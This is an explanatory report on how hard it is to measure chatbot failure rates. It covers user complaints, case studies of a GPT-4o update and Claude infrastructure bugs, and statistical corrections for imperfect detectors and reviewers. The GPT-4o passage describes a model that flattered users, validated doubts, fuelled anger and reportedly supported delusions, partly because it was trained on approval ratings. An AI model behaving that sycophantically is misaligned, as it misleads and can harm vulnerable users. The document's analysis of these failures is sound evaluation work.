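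The average rating was 4.19, and students gave only 6.2% of the conversations a 1 or a 2. But when the researchers read the notes alongside the transcripts, they counted 45 failures, about 23% of the conversations. They counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that the conversation hadn't met its goal, so in all 45 cases the student had noticed a problem.

Low ratings would have been a poor way to find these failures. Only 12 conversations received a 1 or a 2, so a company that investigated only those would have found at most 12 of the 45, a sensitivity of 27%. If it had also investigated the 27 conversations with a 3, it would still have missed at least six. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave the conversation a 4, and wrote in the note that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

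Ojewale and colleagues say that nothing in the transcript marked that conversation as a failure, which seems right about the student's own messages. But a reviewer who looked up the citations in the transcript could also have found the inaccurate ones the student noticed. The note was essential for learning what the student thought, but perhaps not for finding the errors.

Students seem to have minded wasted effort more than false statements. The seven conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57, compared with 2.60 for the ten in which repeated attempts never produced a usable answer. This is weak evidence because the samples are so small. The researchers suggest that students noticed only some of the factual errors, which would also explain the higher ratings.

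Conversations with follow-up messages failed more often than those without (30% against 12%), so a monitoring team might use follow-up messages as a flag. In this sample, that flag would have caught about 36 of the 45 failures (80% sensitivity), but it would also have flagged more than half of the successful conversations. People send follow-up messages after bad answers, but also after good ones when they want more.

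The 23% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails students, because the students submitted the conversations they considered worth reflecting on. Subtracting it from the 63% in WildChat wouldn't give the share of failures that users overlook, because the two studies differ in their users, models, definitions of failure, and who decided whether a conversation had failed.

### Why people who notice a failure stay silent

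For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research, and five used them mainly for simpler things such as factual questions and language learning. Many rephrased the request and tried again. Others started a new conversation, switched to a different chatbot, or took a poor answer and fixed it themselves.

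When a user gives up on a conversation and starts again, the log of the first conversation simply ends. An annotator reading it might call this an invisible failure, even though the user left because they had noticed the failure.

Some interviewees missed problems because they hadn't checked the answers. One relied on a "gut check" of an answer's overall structure, and another copied answers without much thought when short of time. Some could see that something was wrong but couldn't describe it. Several of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

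Sharma and colleagues use "feedback" mostly to mean corrections that users make within a conversation. They cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in only about 4%. In Potts and Sudhof's figures, users reacted to failures in 13% of all conversations, so the rate depends a lot on what counts as a reaction. Users probably report failures to the company even less often than they correct them, because a report takes time and mostly helps other people later, while a correction may improve the next answer.

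Users give little feedback partly because of how the software is designed. Sharma and colleagues built a chatbot interface that lets people comment on particular passages and can ask them to clarify vague complaints. In a trial, 20 people gave more and better feedback with it than with ChatGPT. They all spent at least 20 minutes on assigned writing tasks, so the effect may be smaller for someone with a quick question.

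The number of complaints can change even when the number of failures doesn't. Suppose users notice 40% of a system's failures and report 2% of those, so the company hears about 0.8% of all failures. If a better reporting button raises the reporting rate from 2% to 10%, complaints increase fivefold although the system is no worse. Users still don't notice the other 60% of failures, so a company that relies on user reports, as Meta now does for less severe violations, will miss them however easy it makes reporting.

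### A ChatGPT update that seemed slightly off

Users sometimes notice a failure that a company's tests have missed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

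OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release:

- Its standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model. Their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
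- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI ran before releasing an update measured sycophancy. The testers hadn't identified it either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers, and it chose to release the update.

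The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and other signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much user complaints contributed to the detection compared with its internal signals.

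The A/B test was probably favourable because many people enjoy sycophancy, at least at first, and a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the problem, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. If so, the same bias helped produce the sycophancy and made the test results look better. More test users wouldn't have corrected this, because they would have had the same bias.

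The large number of users probably helped expose the flattery once the update was public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 10,000 objected publicly, that would make 50,000 complaints, while a test with 10,000 users would produce about one. An average rating can hide a small, alarmed minority, but those users can describe what bothers them, and others can then look for it.

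OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases based on qualitative concerns, even when the metrics look good.

### Three bugs behind complaints about Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a problem that took weeks to find, partly because most answers were unaffected. In early August 2025, users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers, but the company couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

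| Bug | Models affected | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

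The routing bug ran for a month before Anthropic began to deploy a fix. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Other users saw nothing unusual, so the reports contradicted one another.

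A hypothetical example shows why both complaints and tests could miss the bug in early August. Suppose users complain about 0.1% of ordinary answers and 1% of misrouted ones, and Claude gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right normally and 40% when misrouted.

| | 0.8% of requests misrouted | 16% misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in total complaints | 7% | 144% |
| Share of complaints that concern misrouted requests | 7% | 66% |
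| Fall in the benchmark score | 0.3 points | 6.4 points |

With 1,000 questions, the benchmark score would typically vary by more than a point through chance alone, enough to hide a 0.3-point fall. A 7% rise in complaints could have many causes, and 93% of the complaints would be about something else. Both signals would be hard to overlook at the peak.

A test can detect a routing error only if its questions pass through the faulty routing. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch such errors. The company also says that its evaluations didn't capture what users were describing, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final result would give full marks to a run in which Claude made a mistake and then corrected it, but a user watching it work would see the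 mistake.

Anthropic had the transcripts, but its privacy rules limit when engineers can read them, especially if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. A complaint could therefore give engineers evidence they might not otherwise see. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. User reports also led it to the problem with Opus 3, about a week after it had fixed the same bug in Haiku 3.5.

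The complaints alone didn't reveal the causes. They spiked on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Three overlapping bugs were causing different symptoms, which together looked like random variation.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another run of complaints, in 2026, to three changes in the company's products, and says it had resolved all three by 20 April. The blogger Willison (2026) highlights one from 26 March, which was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

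InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how the problems users saw varied with when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that Anthropic had made them feel "gaslit" before it confirmed the problem.

A company that reads complaints also has to decide how much evidence it needs before treating them as signs of a real problem. A high threshold makes sense when most complaints concern ordinary mistakes, but it means a real problem has to grow or last before the company believes the people who noticed it first.

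### Complaints and failures without a case report

These cases show that users and testers can notice failures that a company's tests miss, but not how often that happens, because companies write such accounts after they have found a cause. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

Complaints that turn out to be unfounded rarely get a public account, so public accounts don't show how often a company finds a bug after a surge in complaints. Suppose complaints about a model surge 20 times in two years, and the company finds a bug on two of those occasions. The positive predictive value of a surge is then 10%. If there were only three surges, it would be 67%, but readers would see the same two accounts in either case.

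The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's testers. Their unease about the April update looks prescient now, but OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and its account doesn't cover how testers felt about the others. If every new version felt slightly off to them, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

Sometimes a company can't tell whether a complaint was justified. Anthropic suspected that the word-selection bug had affected some requests to Sonnet 4, but it couldn't reproduce the bug there. It reversed the change anyway, so nobody knows whether the bug caused any of the bad answers Sonnet 4 users had complained about.

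Failures that nobody reports leave even less evidence. The routing bug also affected people who used Claude through Google's cloud service, but in fewer than 4 requests per million, so hardly anyone there could have recognised a pattern. Anthropic could count those requests because the same bug had affected far more people on its own platform, and enough of them had complained.

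## Estimating the failure rate from imperfect flags

A company that scans all its transcripts knows what share its scanner flagged, but the share that failed may be much higher or lower. False alarms raise the flagged share and misses lower it, and the two cancel out only by chance. For example, the invented screen with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5.9% of outputs when 1% are failures and 5.1% when 0.1% are.

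### Working backwards from the flags

Someone who knows the scanner's error rates can work backwards to the failure rate. Write a for the share flagged and π for the failure rate. The flagged cases are the real flags plus the false ones:

a = se × π + (1 − sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (a + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the share of cases the scanner flagged minus the share it would flag if nothing had failed. The denominator is the rate at which it flags failures minus the rate at which it flags sound cases.

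Suppose a scanner with 20% sensitivity flags 10% of conversations. If its specificity is 100%, every flag marks a real failure, and the flags catch a fifth of all failures, so the failure rate is 50%. If its specificity is 95%, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05), or 33%. If its specificity is 90%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and the estimate is zero.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the coffee-ordering agent, made a similar calculation. With sensitivities from 18% to 22% and specificities from 95% to 100%, a flagged share of 10% implied that between 29% and 56% of conversations had failed. They call this an illustration because they had not measured the specificity.

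### When the correction fails

The estimate depends more on specificity when failures are rarer. When 1% of outputs are failures, the screen in the first example flags 5.85% of outputs. A team that assumed a specificity of 96% instead of the actual 95% would estimate a failure rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true rate, and a team that assumed 94% would get a negative estimate.

The correction also fails when nothing is flagged. The ordering agent's quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where an analyst confirmed 23 defects. With a = 0, the numerator is sp − 1, which is at most zero, so the estimated failure rate is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

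That is right for this gate, which never read the quality scores and would have passed bad replies at any failure rate. But the absence of flags is informative when the detector has a known, positive sensitivity. If 15% of conversations were failures, a detector that catches 20% of them would flag about 3% of all conversations, and the chance that it would flag none out of 100 is less than 5%. No flags in 100 conversations would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below 15%.

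A sensitivity measured on one version of a system may also be wrong for the next. The invented keyword search caught 84% of failures in an early version but 51% in the next, where 1% of outputs were failures. If the search raises no false alarms, it flags 0.51% of the later outputs. A team that still divides by 0.84 will estimate a failure rate of about 0.6% instead of 1%.

The sensitivity must also use the same unit as the flags. Zhang and colleagues point out that their figure of about 20% is a share of recurring *problems*, whereas the formula needs the share of failed *conversations* that the software flags. For example, if a problem occurs in ten conversations and the software has a 5% chance of catching it each time, it has a 40% chance of catching it at least once. If the software flags 1% of conversations, dividing by 40% gives a failure rate of 2.5%, but dividing by the correct figure,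 5%, gives 20%.

### Correcting an LLM judge with a few human labels

People estimate a judge's error rates by labelling a small random sample of the outputs it has read. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to combine that sample with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator makes poor use of the data because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If a judge has 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the denominator is 0.2, so any error in the numerator becomes five times as large. In simulations with such a judge, the Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best methods.

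An alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating its error rates. If people find failures in 10% of the sample and the judge flags 13% of it, the judge overstates the rate by three percentage points. If the judge then flags 12% of the remaining outputs, PPI estimates a failure rate of 9%.

A refined version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

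estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in the rest − judge's rate in sample)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI, and the example gives 10% − 1%, or 9% again. With λ = 0, it uses only the human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator can be. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still unless the judge is perfect.

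Their formulas also show that a judge helps little when failures are rare. If the judge has labelled a very large set, the best λ is the positive predictive value minus the share of failures among unflagged outputs. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the best λ is about 0.79 when 20% of outputs are failures and 0.15 when 1% are. Adding the judge improves precision as much as tripling the number of human labels would at the 20% failure rate, but only as much as about 15% more labels would at the 1% rate.

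Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real chatbot comparisons, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They used 414 to 494 comparisons per rival and treated a random tenth of the human verdicts as known. The two LLM judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
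|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ and equivalent methods | 27 to 30 points |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 96 points wide rules out almost no possible failure rates. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human verdicts alone would give an interval no wider than about 26 points, so the judges seem to have added no precision even to the best estimates. In several of the tests, the interval calculated from the judge's uncorrected labels alone never contained the true rate.

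All these methods require the human-labelled sample to come from the same population as the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the case where the failure rate has changed between the two. A sample of user complaints wouldn't work, because it greatly overrepresents failures and includes only those that users notice.

### Testing whether failures are rare enough

Someone deciding whether to release a system may need only good evidence that its failure rate is below some limit, not the exact rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on failures into a limit on flags. Suppose the limit is 5% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The judge would flag 9.25% of the outputs of a system exactly at the limit, so a system passes only if the judge flags clearly less than that. The required margin grows when people have labelled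 few outputs, because the judge's error rates are then uncertain.

Feng and colleagues also work out when this test is more powerful than ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. Write t for the limit and f for the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge has read a very large number of outputs, it helps when

(se − f)² × π(1 − π) > t² × se(1 − se)/π + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − π)

The right side comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find 20 failures. The labels alone give an estimated failure rate of 2%, with a standard error (a typical sampling error) of about 0.4 percentage points. If the team uses the same labels to measure the judge's error rates, it learns the false alarm rate to within about 0.7 points and the sensitivity to within about 7 points, because the sensitivity estimate depends on just 20 failures. In a test against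 a 5% limit, these uncertainties make the estimated failure rate uncertain by about 0.9 points, even if the judge reads a million more outputs.

So this judge makes the test worse. It would help only if its false alarm rate were below about 0.5% instead of 5%. With a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 15%, the judge would help as it is.

Feng and colleagues ran experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies. Their test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but versions of PPI usually did better still. They defend their method as a diagnostic, because it shows which of the judge's error rates is causing trouble. A hypothetical test given the exact rates beat every practical method, so much of the difficulty lies in estimating them. They warn that their approximations may become inaccurate when failures are rare.

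### When nobody finds a failure

If people read a sample of transcripts and find nothing wrong, the failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose a reviewer has sensitivity se and somebody checks every flag, so that no false alarm survives. The chance that one transcript leads to a confirmed failure is se × π, and the chance that n independent transcripts lead to none is

(1 − se × π)^n

A sample with no flagged failures rules out a failure rate of π with 95% confidence if the chance of getting such a sample at that rate is 5% or less. If the rate is 5% and a reviewer catches 80% of failures, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one. Since 0.96^74 is just under 0.05, 74 transcripts with no flags are enough. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* rounds this to 75 for human readers and gives 120 for scanners with an assumed sensitivity of 50%.

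| Failure rate to rule out | Sensitivity 100% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

Ruling out a failure rate of π takes roughly 3 / (se × π) transcripts, where se is the sensitivity. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many transcripts, and halving the sensitivity doubles the number.

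The paper describes 50% sensitivity as a conservative assumption for scanners, but several of its own scanners had a lower measured sensitivity. GPT-5.4 caught only 25% of unclear answer formats. At that sensitivity, 120 clean transcripts rule out flaw rates above about 10%, compared with 5% at 50% sensitivity.

The formula also assumes that failures occur independently. If a team runs 12 tasks ten times each, and a flaw in a task affects all ten runs, the 120 transcripts contain only 12 independent chances to find a flaw. If 5% of tasks are flawed, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing 54% of the time.

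Measuring the sensitivity takes more work than the clean sample. The same paper recommends about 100 confirmed failures, enough to estimate a true sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 points. Finding that many requires reading about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts at a 10% failure rate, or 10,000 at 1%. The researchers deliberately read more of the flagged transcripts and still found fewer than 100 examples of each flaw.

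### Two reviewers and the failures both missed

All these methods treat human labels as correct, but people miss failures too. One way to check is to have two people label the same transcripts separately. When two annotators did this for 80 of the ordering agent's test conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9.

| | Second annotator flagged | Second didn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
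| **First annotator flagged** | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| **First didn't flag** | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| **Total** | 9 | 71 | 80 |

They agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. But two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time even if they flag at random. If each had flagged at random at their actual rate, both would have flagged a given conversation with probability 15/80 × 9/80, or 2%, and both would have passed it with probability 65/80 × 71/80, or 72%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 74%.

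Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 80 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.83.

Kappa tends to fall as failures become rarer, even if the reviewers are as good as before. Suppose two reviewers each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and make their mistakes independently.

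| Failure rate | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 51% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 88% | 78% | 0.46 |
| 1% | 90% | 89% | 0.10 |

Raw agreement rises because most outputs are sound and both reviewers pass them, but kappa falls sharply because most flags are now false alarms and the two reviewers seldom raise the same one. Neither figure alone shows whether reviewers have become better or worse. A kappa from a balanced test set also can't be compared directly with one from ordinary output.

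The overlap between two reviewers can also give an estimate of how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Here, the first annotator flagged 8 of the 9 conversations that the second flagged. If the first annotator catches 8/9 of *all* defective conversations, then the 15 flags are 8/9 of the total, which is

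15 × 9 / 8 ≈ 17

Between them, the two annotators flagged 16 conversations, so the estimate implies that both missed about one defective conversation. This calculation, which Zhang and colleagues didn't make, assumes that every flag was right. But they report that only 7 of the 8 disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. Dropping the flag from the eighth would lower the estimate to 15 or 16.

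The larger problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same failures. Suppose there are 40 failures, half of them easy to see and half hard, and each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 22 failures, and they have about 17 in common. Capture–recapture then gives 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28, which is 12 too few. If neither reviewer could see the hard failures, the estimate would be 20, and no one could tell from the data that there were 20 more.

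Two people with the same training, or two language models with the same instructions, can agree closely and both be wrong. An estimate from two such reviewers is therefore better read as a minimum, if someone has confirmed the flags. Pairing a person with a scanner may give a better estimate, because they are less likely to miss the same failures.

### Signs of psychosis in ChatGPT messages

OpenAI has published estimates for events so rare that all these problems apply. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports the company's estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users have conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.01% of messages contain such signs. The first figure is seven times the second, presumably because one such message is enough to count a user.

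If the failure rate is 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one failure. Collecting 100 failures to test a detector would mean reading about a million messages, so some kind of automatic search is unavoidable.

Correcting that search for its errors would be very hard. Suppose a detector catches every such message and has 99.9% specificity. It flags 0.11% of messages, and ten out of eleven flags are false. If its developers misjudged the specificity by one hundredth of a percentage point, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be either zero (at 99.89%) or twice the true rate (at 99.91%). They would do better to have people check the flags.

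A failure is a bad reply to one of these messages, not the message itself, so the failure rate is the share of such messages multiplied by the share of them that get bad replies. If, hypothetically, one in ten of those replies were bad, the failure rate would be one message in 100,000.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that led to a 65 to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standard. The Star reports a smaller reduction of 39 to 52% relative to GPT-4o, based on experts' judgments of the replies. Both are relative reductions, so they don't show how many bad replies remain.

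The company's test scores can't fill that gap. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Difficult cases are useful for comparing two models, but their error rate would probably greatly overstate ChatGPT's share of bad replies.

### Reading some of the unflagged cases

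A team can estimate the overall failure rate with stratified sampling, which means drawing separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged cases and scaling up the results, as in the correction for the cancer scan. The team can use the scanner's flags to set how many cases people read from each group, as long as they read some from every group.

At a 1% failure rate, the hypothetical screen flags 585 of 10,000 outputs and leaves 10 of the 100 failures among the other 9,415. Suppose people have time to read 1,000 outputs. If they read a random sample of all the outputs, they will find about 10 failures, and their estimate of the failure rate will have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If they instead read random samples of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs, the standard error falls to about 0.14 points. They also no longer need to know the screen's sensitivity or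 specificity, because they measure the failure rate in each group directly.

The estimate of missed failures remains rough. The 500 unflagged outputs contain half a failure on average, so people will find none about 59% of the time. Each failure they find represents about 19 in the full collection. If they find none, and would have recognised any in their sample, they can rule out more than about 56 missed failures, but that limit is far above the true number of 10.

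The target sample for testing the benchmark scanners was 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Even if readers catch every flaw, finding none in 25 unflagged transcripts only rules out a flaw rate above about 11% among the unflagged ones. Pooling several benchmarks gives a tighter limit for the whole group but can hide a high flaw rate in one of them.

Reading unflagged cases can also reduce the failure rate when people correct what they find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of what they pay out. Reviewers can correct mistakes before the money goes out, but they don't have time to check every case fully.

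The simulation compares three ways to use reviewers' time. In ordinary review, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest first. In the second approach, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and reviewers check only those. In the combined approach, reviewers check the flags first and then search cases without flags. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above 6% get below it.

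| Detectable errors that the AI flags | AI flags alone | Flags plus ordinary review | Ordinary review alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% (main case) | 19 | 26 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 | 25 |

Adding ordinary review to the flags gets six to eight more jurisdictions below the limit. Even an AI that flags every detectable error leaves six jurisdictions above the limit, because some errors leave no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. Which errors the AI can detect matters more than how reliably it flags them. When Chohlas-Wood varied the types of error the AI could detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the limit.

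The last column shows that ordinary review without any AI does nearly as well. The flags mainly reduce cost. Where both approaches succeed, ordinary review alone typically costs about seven times as much as the combined approach.

That ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The analysis assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. If ordinary checks also succeeded 80% of the time, the ratio would fall to 2.8, and ordinary review alone would get all 27 jurisdictions below the limit. The costs also exclude building the AI system.

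Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI system's flags by taking errors that auditors had already found, dropping some at random, and adding false flags so that 80% of all flags were correct. A real system would probably miss the same kinds of error repeatedly, which could leave some states with much worse results than others. Chohlas-Wood also used hindsight to choose the best set of checks for each state, which overstates how well both approaches that use ordinary review would perform.

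In the main version of the combined approach, reviewers check only the flagged problem in flagged cases and don't search the rest. This is partly why the District of Columbia misses the target. It needs to eliminate about 57% of its payment errors by value and eliminates 55%. When Chohlas-Wood had reviewers follow the risk ranking and also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below the limit, though usually at a higher cost.
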